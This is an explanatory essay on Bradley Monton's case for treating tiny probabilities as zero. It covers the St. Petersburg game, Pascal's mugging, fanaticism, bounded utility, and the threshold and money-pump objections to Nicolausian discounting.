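# Bradley Monton's argument against maximizing expected utility for tiny probabilities

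## Monton and the puzzles about tiny probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that we should treat very small probabilities as zero when deciding what to do, however much is at stake. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, a 2019 article in *Philosophers' Imprint*, he argues against the orthodox theory of rational choice, according to which a rational person always picks the option with the highest expected utility.

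Monton took his BA at Rice University and his PhD at Princeton, where his 1999 dissertation was on interpretations of quantum mechanics. In 2001 he was in the philosophy department of the University of Kentucky, where he wrote *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank* (2001), an early paper on whether we can infer from our place in human history how soon humanity will end. The University of Colorado's *University Catalog 2012-2013* (2012) lists him as an associate professor of philosophy at Boulder. Most of the publications listed under his name on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, are about physics, probability and religion. In *Seeking God in Science* (2009) he argued, as an atheist, that intelligent design deserves serious consideration as a scientific theory. In 2011 he defended Pascal's Wager against one objection to it. The Wager is the argument that any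 chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God the better bet.

### Expected utility

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the person choosing, or how much she prefers it to the alternatives. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a lottery with a 50% chance of $100, a 30% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of $200. If each dollar is worth one unit of utility, the lottery's expected utility is (0.5 × 100) + (0.3 × 300) + (0.2 × 200) = 180, even though none of the prizes is $180. Someone who maximizes expected utility would take this lottery over a sure $170 but not over a sure $190.

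One argument for letting an average guide a single choice appeals to the long run. Over a great many lotteries of this kind, the average winnings will almost certainly be close to $180 per lottery. But Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that this argument depends on which gambles people face. Suppose the good outcome is so improbable that it will almost certainly never happen, even over the whole history of a species. Then refusing the gamble every time is overwhelmingly likely to turn out best, whatever the gamble's expected utility.

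The other main defence of the principle comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences among lotteries satisfy four axioms chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility. Completeness requires that, of any two lotteries, she finds one at least as good as the other. Transitivity requires that if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she finds A at least as good as C. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

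The fourth axiom, Independence, says that someone who prefers one option to another must still prefer it when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third option. Suppose someone prefers a week in Rome to a week in Oslo and can choose between two coin flips. The first sends her to Rome on heads, the second sends her to Oslo on heads, and she stays at home on tails in either case. Independence requires her to prefer the first flip. The rationale is that tails has the same result in both flips, so it gives her no reason to change her mind about heads. Anyone who replaces expected utility maximization with a different rule has to give up at least one of these four axioms, and each looks reasonable by itself.

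### The St. Petersburg game

The oldest puzzle for the theory dates from 1713, when the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described a dice game in a letter. Gabriel Cramer replaced the die with a coin in 1728. Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli discussed the game in 1738 in the journal of the Imperial Academy of Sciences in St. Petersburg, and the game is named after the city. In the modern version, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the prize is 2^n dollars, where n is the number of flips.

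| Flip on which heads first appears | Probability | Prize | Probability × prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | $1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $4 | $1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $8 | $1 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | $1,024 | $1 |
| n | 1/2ⁿ | $2ⁿ | $1 |

Each further flip halves the probability and doubles the prize, so every possible run adds $1 to the expected value. A run can be any length, so the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … is infinite, and a person who maximizes expected money should pay any finite price for one play.

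Yet the player wins $4 or less three times in four. Someone who paid a million dollars to play would need at least nineteen tails in a row to get her money back, which has a chance of about one in 524,000. Kosonen quotes Nicolaus Bernoulli's remark that "no person of good sense" would wish to give even 20 coins. The first twenty rows of the full table contribute only $20 to the infinite expected value. The rest comes from games that last more than twenty flips, which have a combined probability of less than one in a million.

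The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued that nobody could honestly offer this game, because no bank could cover the larger prizes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* gives a reply by Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson. A player who thinks the offer is almost certainly a fraud still gives some probability to its being genuine, and any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite value, is infinite. Doubt therefore doesn't lower the price unless the player is completely certain that the offer is a fraud.

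Daniel Bernoulli replied that money has diminishing utility. An extra thousand dollars helps a poor person much more than a rich one, so a prize twice as large is less than twice as good. He proposed that utility grows as the logarithm of wealth, so each doubling of a fortune adds the same amount of utility. Long runs then matter little, even though the prizes keep doubling. For a player with no other money, the game is exactly as good as a sure $4. Cramér had made a similar proposal ten years earlier, using square roots instead of logarithms. This made his version of the game, where the first prize is one coin, worth about 2.9 coins.

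This solves the puzzle about dollars, but the economist Karl Menger showed in 1934 that larger prizes bring it back. If Bernoulli's utility is measured by the base-2 logarithm and the prizes are $4, $16, $256, $65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before, then their utilities are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and each run again adds exactly 1 to the sum. The simplest version states the prizes in utility from the start. The player wins 2ⁿ units of whatever she values, so diminishing returns on money no longer matter. Kosonen credits Monton with a more concrete version in which the prize is days of life. A person may well think the second thousand days of a happy life are as good as the first thousand, even if she doesn't think the same of the second million dollars.

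### Pascal's mugging

The St. Petersburg game has infinitely many possible outcomes, but *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) raises much the same problem with finite numbers. In this short dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to talk the mathematician Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. He offers to come back the next day with ten times its contents, or 100 livres. Pascal refuses, and when pressed he puts the chance that the man will keep his word at perhaps 1 in 1,000. The mugger then raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, or 20,000 livres. Pascal reasonably replies that the man is far less likely to bring that much than to bring 100 livres, since he doubts that the man has so much money.

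So the mugger changes his story and claims to have magical powers from the "Seventh Dimension" that let him deliver any finite amount of utility. Pascal puts the probability of this at 1 in a quadrillion, and the probability that the mugger both has the powers and will use them to keep any promise, however extravagant, at 1 in 10 quadrillion. Because Pascal has fixed this second probability before hearing the size of the promise, he can no longer give his earlier reply.

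The 10 livres in Pascal's wallet are worth one happy day to him. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days, with a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of being kept, has an expected value of one day, so it would be a fair trade for the wallet. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days. At the same probability, that offer has an expected value of 100 days, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

The obvious objection is that the probability should not stay fixed. Kosonen reports an argument by Peter Baumann that the chance of the mugger keeping his promise should fall as the promise grows, and fall faster than the utility rises. This is right for money, as Pascal saw, but harder to defend for magic. Once Pascal has granted that the stranger might be able to do anything, he has no clear reason to think him a thousand times less likely to deliver a thousand times as much. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested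 such a reason for cases where the mugger promises to affect vast numbers of people. In a world with that many people, very few could be in a position to decide the fate of all the others, so each of us should think it very unlikely that we are. Kosonen notes that this suggestion has much less force when the prize is a longer life for the person who pays, because it is not so surprising that someone should have great control over her own future.

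Bostrom credits the name and the idea of his dialogue to earlier informal discussion and to a blog post by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky 2007) imagines a threat instead of a promise: a stranger demands five dollars, or else he will use powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. With three arrows, the number is already a tower of exponents, all threes, more than seven trillion levels high, and the fourth makes it vastly bigger. Yudkowsky was thinking of an artificial intelligence that gives simpler hypotheses a higher probability. Because a few symbols can name such a number, the threat stays fairly simple as the number of victims grows, and its probability doesn't fall fast enough to offset that growth. Yudkowsky was sure that he would not pay but unsure why. One explanation he considered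 was "Do I drop sufficiently small probabilities from consideration entirely?" Monton's paper, published twelve years later, argues that we should.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, argue that the mugging is a deeper problem than the St. Petersburg paradox. One point in favor of their view is that a theorist can set the St. Petersburg game aside because its expected utility is not a finite number, which leaves the theory without proper guidance to offer. Every number in the mugging is finite, so the theory definitely implies that the victim should pay.

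### Fanaticism

Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the general view behind Pascal's choice, that for any sure good, a large enough prize is better, however small its probability. In Kosonen's more exact statement, for any probability p above zero and any finite utility u, there is some utility U so large that a chance p of U, and otherwise nothing, is better than u for certain. Yudkowsky's threat relies on the negative version, that for any sure harm, a tiny chance of something sufficiently terrible is worse.

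Expected utility maximization leads to fanaticism only if there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. A probability p of gaining utility U has an expected utility of p times U, which is better than a certain gain of u whenever U is greater than u divided by p. The smaller p is, the larger U must be, and fanaticism requires that a large enough U always exists. If utility cannot exceed a million units, no prize with a probability below one in a million can beat a certain gain of one unit, so fanaticism is false.

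A ceiling on utility would also make the value of the St. Petersburg game finite, and the economist Kenneth Arrow recommended one for that reason. The Continuity axiom gives him some support, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Continuity requires that some gamble between $1 and a prize of infinite utility be exactly as good as a sure $2. No such gamble exists, because even the slightest chance of the infinite prize makes the gamble better than $2, and without that chance the player just gets $1. The St. Petersburg game with prizes in utility causes the same problem, so anyone who keeps Continuity for such games has to accept that utility is bounded.

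If the upper limit on utility is very high, fanaticism is strictly false, but the mugger can still succeed. Suppose utility rises in proportion to happy days up to a limit of 100,000 quadrillion days. Pascal's deal falls far below that limit, so he still pays. A low limit would let him keep his wallet, but he would then have to say that beyond some modest number, further happy days add almost nothing, and he has told the mugger that 2,000 days are twice as good as 1,000. Kosonen argues that any limit, high or low, will sometimes lead people who value outcomes by adding up everyone's well-being to choose options that are better for no one and worse for some. Monton's rule places the limit on probabilities instead of utilities.

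## The argument that we should not maximize expected utility

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton concludes from the St. Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging that people who maximize expected utility will, in some situations, needlessly and very probably end up "poor and on death's door". His argument has the following steps.

1. In some situations, anyone who maximizes expected utility must accept a gamble with a tiny chance of an enormous gain, even if it costs her almost everything she has.
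2. Someone who accepts such a gamble will very probably end up poor and close to death.
3. This loss is needless, because she could have refused.
4. A theory of rational choice that requires people to ruin themselves needlessly is wrong.

Monton concludes that we should not maximize expected utility. A gambler who does this with her money will probably end up poor. If she stakes her remaining days of life on a St. Petersburg game that pays in days, she will probably be left with only a few.

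Monton also gives a moral version of the mugging. A stranger hands you a baby and asks you to torture it, claiming that this will prevent the unjust suffering of a great many creatures in a distant galaxy. You think this very unlikely. But if your probability stays the same as the stranger raises the number of creatures, the expected suffering prevented will eventually exceed the baby's suffering. A consequentialist who maximizes expected value must then torture the baby.

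This version makes the conclusion harder to dismiss. Someone who gambles away her own wallet can say that it was hers to lose, but here the gamble harms another person. However, this version is weaker evidence about small probabilities. Many people would refuse to torture a baby even if they were certain that the stranger was telling the truth, so their refusal may have nothing to do with the odds.

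### Bounded utilities

The low ceiling on utility that would let Pascal keep his wallet also affects choices in which no probability is small. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone whose utility would come extremely close to the ceiling if she had 10^10 more years of happy life. She must choose between two bets on a fair coin. One gives her 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives her 10^80 happy years on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Because the extra years add almost no utility, she has to give up a 50% chance of them to avoid a 50% chance of one more second of misery.

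Kosonen's objection, that a ceiling can favour options that are better for no one and worse for some, is about choices that affect many people. Suppose a million people will each gain three happy days if a coin lands heads and lose one if it lands tails. Each gains a day on average, so if happy days are all that matters to them and they don't mind risk, the flip is better for each of them. But if the world's total happiness is already close enough to the ceiling, gaining three million days adds less utility than losing one million takes away. The theory then implies that the coin shouldn't be flipped, even though flipping it is better for everyone.

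A ceiling on utility can also make a long shot the option with the highest expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was as good as the present, but cannot rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the past was good, the world is already near the ceiling and any further benefit adds almost no utility. A policy that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true can therefore have higher expected utility than one that helps everyone if it is false.

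These are reasons to dislike a ceiling, but they don't restore Monton's first premise. Someone who accepts these drawbacks of a low ceiling can maximize expected utility and keep her wallet. His argument works against people whose utilities have no upper limit or a very high one.

### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan want to refuse the mugger without putting a ceiling on utility. In their continuation of Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal first tries to protect himself by assigning lower probabilities to larger promises. If the mugger promises x days of bliss, Pascal puts the chance that he will deliver at 1 in 1,000,000 × (x + 1,000). The expected value of any promise is then less than a millionth of a day of bliss.

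The mugger responds by bringing in his Boss. She says that if he was going to promise x days, 2^x others like him will silently promise the same. Pascal had put the probability of a promise of x days at 1 in 2^x, so the number of extra muggers exactly offsets the low probability. Each possible large promise now adds nearly a millionth of a day to the expected value of paying. There is no limit to how many days the mugger might promise, so the sum is infinite. Pascal finds the story so unlikely that he divides the sum by 1,000 quadrillion, but it is still infinite. He could switch to probabilities that fall exponentially, but his only reason would be that he doesn't want to pay.

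A stranger then points out that if Pascal refuses, someone else with magical powers might reward him for refusing with just as many days of bliss. Pascal has no more reason to expect one reward than the other, so they cancel out, and he should keep his 10 livres. The similar "many gods" objection to Pascal's Wager is that other possible gods might reward different conduct. Hiller and Hasan add that the mugger's request is evidence against his story, since a being with such powers would have little need for money.

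Critics reject Monton's view that we can ignore a possibility just because it is improbable. They argue that a driver should take into account the slight chance that a single car journey will make climate change worse, because staying at home has no matching chance of doing the same harm.

This reply works only if the two sides balance exactly. Suppose Pascal thinks that paying makes the bliss more likely by one part in 10^30, perhaps because the mugger has given his word. A promise of more than 10^30 days is then worth the wallet. The stranger concedes that if the two sides don't balance, "maybe he should take your offer". The reply also does little about the St. Petersburg game, where the coin fixes the probabilities. Pascal says that after fifty heads in a row he would suspect madness or a simulation, but he is then doubting whether anyone could really be playing the game as described.

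### Predictable losses

Even if the theory requires these gambles, its defenders can deny that the losses are needless. One defence is the long-run argument, but Pascal, the mugger's victim, would need an absurdly long run. At the odds he gives the mugger, he could hand over a wallet every day for 27 trillion years, about 2,000 times the age of the universe, and have only a 63% chance of getting the promised reward even once.

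In a dialogue called "Pascal's Hell", Kosonen turns the long-run argument against maximizing expected utility. Satan offers to flip a coin for humanity. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, and then he will return with the same offer. If it ever lands heads, he will create a thousand googolplex happy planets, where a googolplex is a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. The coin is so biased that even if humanity accepts all 20 million offers, the chance of it ever landing heads is one in a googolplex. Pascal accepts because the expected value is enormous, and humanity almost certainly faces a billion years of torture.

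Here the long-run argument favours refusing every time. It may still justify maximizing expected utility in a life of ordinary risks, but Monton does not dispute that.

Michael Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, similarly argues that all but the most risk-averse people, considering a whole series of moral decisions, would prefer that we always choose the option with the highest expected value, and that this preference should guide each choice. This is persuasive when the series contains many moderate risks that even out. But a series of muggings is itself a long shot, so someone who refuses a single mugging has much the same reason to refuse the series.

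Another defence is that a good policy may predictably lose. In *Expected Utility Maximization*, Carlsmith and Balasubramanian draw on Carlsmith's earlier essay *Why it can be OK to predictably lose*. Rescue cases make the idea plausible. Suppose a lifeboat crew can either save one person for certain or take a 1% chance of saving a thousand others. If the crew gambles, it will save nobody 99% of the time. But if none of the 1,001 people knows which of them could be saved for certain, they would all want the crew to gamble, because each has about a 1% chance of rescue if it does and only about a 0.1% chance if it doesn't.

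So a high probability of loss can't be enough to make a choice irrational. Monton must also claim that the loss is needless, which can mean two things. If it means only that the gambler could have refused and would almost certainly have been better off, then the lifeboat crew's failure is needless too, and the crew did nothing wrong. If it means that she got nothing worth having in return, she can answer that she got a chance of an enormous gain. Monton thinks such a chance is worth nothing when it is small enough, but that is the conclusion of his argument, so he can't also use it as a premise.

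### The devil's trades

That leaves the intuition that no sensible theory would require people to ruin themselves for a tiny chance. Jacob Barrett shares this intuition in *In Defence of Moderation*. He takes a decision theory to be an account of what to choose insofar as we aim to promote value, and he objects that a fanatical theory requires us to pass up sure things of moderate value for actions "that almost certainly won't work". He argues that we should adopt a moderate theory instead.

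Beckstead and Thomas show that every alternative has its own drawback. In their example, you are about to die, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works with a probability of 0.999. You accept, and he offers a hundred years with a probability of 0.999². Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

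| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 693 | 10^693 | about 1/2 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks favorable, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. There are only three ways to respond.

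- **Recklessness** means accepting every trade, however small the probability becomes. It is almost exactly what other philosophers call fanaticism.
- **Timidity** means that at some point, a slight fall in the probability of a good outcome outweighs any finite increase in its size, however "slight" is defined.
- **Non-transitivity** means giving up the Transitivity axiom, so that the last ticket need not be better than the first even though each is better than the one before.

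The proof starts with any sure good. If timidity is false, a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for a slight fall in its probability, so we can build a chain of options, each better than the one before. A finite number of slight falls can bring the probability as close to zero as we like. If betterness is transitive, the final option, a tiny chance of a much larger prize, is better than the sure good, which is what recklessness claims. The proof doesn't assume that we should maximize expected utility, so giving up expected utility doesn't avoid the choice between timidity, recklessness and denying transitivity.

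Monton avoids recklessness by being timid. Somewhere along the chain he must refuse a trade that lowers the probability by 0.1%, even if the devil multiplies the years by a trillion instead of ten. If that refusal also seems irrational, Monton can't reject expected utility maximization just because it has an unacceptable implication, since his own view has one too, and he has to argue that his is easier to accept.

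Timidity has stranger results when part of the outcome is beyond anyone's control. Suppose we can create some happy lives with a minute probability, or a trillion times as many with a trillion times the probability. The second plan seems obviously better. Now suppose that a distant galaxy, which we can't affect, will contain as many happy lives as the first plan would create, but only in the circumstances in which the second plan would succeed. Counting those lives too, the first plan very slightly raises the probability that there will be any lives at all, while the second leaves that probability unchanged but makes the number of lives vastly larger.

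Beckstead and Thomas show that for some numbers, a timid theory must deny that the second plan is better. On a simple version of Monton's rule, which ignores possibilities below a threshold probability, this happens when the original probability is just below the threshold and the first plan raises it just above.

### Arguments for fanaticism

If distant galaxies should make no difference to our choices, there is a direct argument for fanaticism. Kosonen gives a version very similar to one by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, who published a defence of fanaticism in 2022. It uses stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a probability of reaching every level of value, and a higher probability of reaching some level.

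Suppose a safe option creates one happy life for certain, and a risky option has a 1% chance of creating 991 and otherwise creates none. Neither dominates the other. Now add a distant planet that will contain some number of happy lives from 1 to 990, each number with a probability of 0.1%. In the remaining 1% of cases it will contain none, and those are the cases in which the risky option pays off. The totals for both places are these:

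| Total happy lives | Probability with the safe option | Probability with the risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Each number from 2 to 990 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 991 | 0.1% | 1% |

The only difference is that the risky option moves 0.9% of the probability from one life to 991, so it is clearly better. If the distant planet is irrelevant, the risky option must also be better without it. The same construction works for any probability above zero, provided the prize is large enough.

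Christian Tarsney, whose 2020 work Kosonen cites alongside Wilkinson's, also argues that uncertainty about the rest of the world can make a risky option stochastically dominant. He draws the more cautious conclusion that realistic uncertainty justifies many ordinary gambles with high expected value, but that dominance does not require us to accept gambles that depend on sufficiently small probabilities.

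Monton's defenders can attack the assumption that distant places are irrelevant. Kosonen reports a proof by Jeffrey Sanford Russell that this assumption contradicts stochastic dominance for options with infinitely many possible outcomes. Suppose a St. Petersburg game awards happy lives, and a worse game always awards one life fewer. If distant places are irrelevant, two copies of the better game, one here and one far away, must be better than two copies of the worse one.

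But we can link the games so that this is false. Suppose one coin decides both copies of the better game, so that each pays 2ⁿ lives. A second coin decides which copy of the worse game pays one life, and the other copy pays 2 × 2ⁿ − 1. Each copy still has the right probabilities by itself, but each pair always pays 2 × 2ⁿ lives in total, so neither pair is better. The argument for fanaticism needs the assumption only for options with finitely many outcomes, but it is hard to see why distant places should matter only for options with infinitely many.

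Recklessness also leads to a paradox much like that of the original St. Petersburg game. Beckstead and Thomas start with any prize and find a second prize so large that a one-half chance of it is better than the first for certain, then a third so large that a one-quarter chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on forever. A gamble that offers all these chances together is better than every prize it can yield. Whatever a player wins, she would rather give it back and play again. A reckless person can avoid this only by denying that one option is at least as good as another when it turns out at least as well in every case.

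Someone who maximizes expected utility will also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good, because the infinite reward is better than the finite prize for which she would already take the same chance. She therefore can't dismiss Pascal's Wager just because God's existence is improbable, unless she is certain that the reward is impossible. Under Monton's rule, an atheist who thinks heaven is sufficiently improbable can leave it out of her decision, however large the reward.

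## The rule of treating small probabilities as zero

Monton calls his rule Nicolausian discounting. Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting* quotes the rule as "small probabilities should be discounted down to zero before maximizing expected utility". On the simplest reading, a person picks a threshold and drops every outcome whose probability is below it. She then scales up the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1 again, and chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

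At a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the St. Petersburg game has a finite expected value of $13. The chance that the first head comes on the thirteenth flip is 1 in 8,192, which is above the threshold. The chance that it comes on the fourteenth is 1 in 16,384, so that outcome and all later ones are dropped. Each of the thirteen remaining outcomes contributes $1, and rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1 adds less than a cent.

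The rule is named after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it as a solution to his own puzzle. In 1714 he wrote, in Monton's translation, that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and assumed to be zero". He knew such cases could contribute a lot to the expected value, and he thought the suggestion deserved careful examination.

In 2014, the philosopher Nicholas Smith defended the weaker claim that we may ignore small probabilities, whereas Monton thinks that we should. Smith argues that no practical rule can demand infinite precision, so a person who ignores outcomes with a probability of zero may also ignore those with a probability close enough to zero. Hayley Clatterbuck, in Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, compares this to a building plan that calls for a board 10.5 cm wide and allows an error of 2 mm.

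But as she points out, a builder can give a reason for the 2 mm, perhaps that the fittings work equally well anywhere in that range. Ignoring small probabilities changes the price of the St. Petersburg game from infinity to $13, and Smith needs a reason to think this difference doesn't matter. His conclusion is also too weak for Monton's purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if we are merely permitted to ignore small probabilities, someone who takes them into account and pays a fortune for the game has not acted irrationally.

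### Choosing a threshold

The naturalist Buffon and the mathematician Condorcet both proposed thresholds in the eighteenth century, and both used mortality figures.

| Author | Threshold | Basis | Value of the St. Petersburg game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a 56-year-old man will die within a day | $13 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | Difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's | $17 |
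| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | The price Monton would pay for the game | $50 |

Buffon reasoned that a healthy man of 56 doesn't worry about dying in the next 24 hours. But the fact that people ignore a risk doesn't show that they are right to.

Monton says he would pay $50 to play the St. Petersburg game if money had no diminishing utility, so his threshold for treating a probability as zero must lie between 1 in 2^50 and 1 in 2^51. He thinks different people can reasonably have different thresholds, but each person should use the same one for every decision, whereas Smith lets the threshold vary from one lottery to the next.

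This method gives Monton a definite number, but he then can't use the threshold to explain why $50 is a sensible price. A personal threshold may be acceptable when someone is choosing for herself, since people also differ in how much risk they like. Kosonen finds it less plausible in ethics, where we want to know which option is better and not just which one somebody prefers.

She also argues, following Beckstead and Thomas, that no threshold excludes all the objectionable gambles and nothing else. Pascal thought the mugger had a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping his promise, so with Monton's threshold Pascal keeps his wallet. If Pascal had put the chance at 1 in a quadrillion, he would still have paid for a large enough promise, which seems just as foolish. Buffon's threshold would protect him in both cases, but it would also let him go without a seatbelt on any drive with a 1 in 100,000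 chance of a crash.

The philosopher Martin Peterson suggests that the threshold is vague, so some probabilities are clearly negligible, others clearly aren't, and some are in between. This makes the cutoff look less arbitrary, but it doesn't make a gamble just above the vague region any more sensible.

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, object to a similar rule in risk regulation, which lets officials ignore sufficiently small risks. They argue that an acceptable threshold would have to depend on how many people are exposed, and that this leads to a dilemma. Suppose a chemical gives each person a one in a million chance of dying, and the threshold is 1 in 10,000. In a village of 50 people, the chance that anyone dies is about 1 in 20,000, so the village council ignores it. If every village in a country of 10 million does the same, about ten people will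 die. A national regulator could avoid this by considering the whole population, but would then also have to consider future generations and every other chemical they might be exposed to. Nobody can do that calculation.

This objection is strong against Buffon's threshold but weaker against Monton's. If all 8 billion people alive each took a 1 in 2 quadrillion risk of death, the chance that anyone would die would be only about 1 in 250,000. Risks that small become serious only if they add up over a vast number of people or acts.

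### Which outcomes to ignore

Even with a threshold as low as Monton's, the rule assigns zero probability to every possible order of a shuffled deck of cards, though one of them has to come up. Each order has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10^67, far below the threshold. The obvious solution is to treat outcomes with the same utility as a single outcome. If nobody cares how the cards are ordered, the shuffle has one outcome, with a probability of 1.

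In *How to discount small probabilities*, Pruss (2022) describes a game for which the rule doesn't work. Suppose a machine picks a whole number at random from −1 to 20,000 and pays the player that many dollars. Each of the 20,002 numbers has a probability of less than 1 in 10,000, and each pays a different amount. Someone who ignores every outcome with a probability below 1 in 10,000 therefore ignores them all and values the game at zero, even though its average payoff is $9,999.50 and the most she can lose is a dollar.

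She could instead stop ignoring outcomes once their total probability reaches the threshold, but then she has to decide which outcomes to ignore first. Starting with the low numbers makes the game look slightly better than it is, and starting with the high ones makes it look slightly worse.

Under tail discounting, the player ranks the outcomes from worst to best, then ignores 1 in 10,000 of the total probability at each end. In Pruss's game this removes about two numbers from each end, and the average of the rest is still $9,999.50. Pruss himself proposes a slightly different rule, which splits the threshold between the two ends and replaces extreme payoffs with less extreme ones. The player then treats 20,000 as 19,999 and −1 as 0, and again values the game at $9,999.50.

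Kosonen shows that tail discounting also avoids a strange result of the simple rule, which can lower a ticket's value when the ticket is improved. Suppose the threshold is 3%, and a ticket has a 50% chance of paying $10, a 1% chance of paying $100 and a 49% chance of paying nothing. Under the simple rule, we ignore the $100 and value the ticket at about $5.05. Now suppose the organizers raise the prize from $10 to $100 in one fiftieth of the cases where the ticket would have paid $10. The new ticket is better in those cases and never worse. But the chance of $100 is now 2%, which is still below the threshold, so we ignore it and value the new ticket at $5.00.

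Monton's remedy for such cases is to add a separate requirement of dominance, which tells us to prefer an option that is sometimes better than another and never worse. This fixes the ticket example, but not all the problems with ignoring improbable states of the world that Barrington (2022) raises in *Deontological decision theory*. He objects that people who ignore such states are indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. Dominance doesn't settle the choice if the two risks arise in different circumstances, because neither option is then sometimes better and never worse. We could use the ignored probabilities to break ties, but a person would still refuse to pay a penny to replace a 1 in 20,000 risk of death with a 1 in 20 million risk. Barrington also points out that such people won't bet on an ignored possibility at any odds.

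Tail discounting has a different weakness. It lets Pascal ignore the mugger's promise only if a prize that good is in the extreme tail of everything that might happen to him. But the real Pascal believed in heaven. If he thinks he has a reasonable chance of getting there, a quadrillion happy days is no longer an extreme outcome for him, and the mugger's offer counts in full.

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that most practical choices slightly change a middling probability. For example, a voter's candidate usually has a middling chance of winning, and her vote raises it very slightly. Suppose you already have about a 50% chance of a prize worth 10^18 happy days, and you can either raise that chance by 1 in 10^17 or have one extra happy day for certain. The increase is worth ten days in expectation, so someone who maximizes expected utility gives up the certain day. Someone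 who uses tail discounting does the same, because winning the prize and missing it are both too likely to fall in the tails.

State discounting handles the mugger better. A person who uses it ignores states of the world whose probability is below the threshold, however good or bad their outcomes are. The state in which the mugger tells the truth is very improbable whether or not Pascal is going to heaven, so Pascal would ignore it. But this version has the same trouble with Pruss's game as the simple rule, because each number the machine might pick is a separate state with a probability below the threshold. A person could lower her threshold until the numbers count. If the top prize were then changed from $20,000 to $1 trillion, the one number that wins it would add about $50 million to the value of the game, even though she would ignore the same chance of $1 trillion offered by itself.

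State discounting can also make preferences cyclic. In one of Kosonen's examples, a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and we ignore any state with a probability below 2%.

| Option | Number 1 | Number 2 | Numbers 3 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

When we compare A with B, numbers 1 and 2 lead to the same results, so they form a single state with a probability of 2%. This is just enough to count, and A is better, with an expected value of $20 against $10. When we compare B with C, number 1 is a state by itself with a probability of 1%, so we ignore it, and B is better because $10 is more than $1. When we compare C with A, numbers 1 and 2 are separate states and we ignore both, so C is better because $1 is more than nothing. So A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A.

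We could avoid the circle by dividing the states in light of all three options at once. Then we would ignore numbers 1 and 2 throughout and choose B. But if someone withdrew C, which we weren't going to choose anyway, we would have to switch from B to A.

Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that anyone who wants to ignore small probabilities needs a procedure that separates the mugger's promise from the harmless small probabilities in a game like Pruss's. According to Cibinel, any such procedure will either lead to fanatical choices as bad as those of expected utility maximization or produce circular preferences, even if the threshold varies with the context. Monton concedes that he does not yet have a "perfectly rational, reasonable decision theory" to offer, and if Cibinel is right, refining the rule won't give him one.

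### Independence and the money pump

Every version of the rule also conflicts with Independence. At a threshold of 1 in 10,000, a 1 in 5,000 chance of $1 million is better than a sure $10. If we cut both chances to a tenth by adding a 90% chance of getting nothing, the choice is between a 1 in 50,000 chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $10. The first chance is now below the threshold, so the second option is better. Independence doesn't allow this reversal, since we changed both options in the same way.

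Kosonen describes a money pump, a series of trades in which someone with these preferences pays for something she could have had for free. With the numbers above, it works as follows.

1. A woman has a ticket with a 10% chance of winning $10. If she wins, a dealer will offer to exchange the $10 for a 1 in 5,000 chance of $1 million.
2. She knows that she would accept, because by then the chance of $1 million would be above her threshold.
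3. So if she does nothing now, she has in effect a 1 in 50,000 chance of $1 million, which she values at zero.
4. The dealer offers to cancel the later exchange for ten cents. She pays, because a 10% chance of $10 is worth $1 to her.

She could have kept the ticket and the ten cents by turning down the exchange when the time came.

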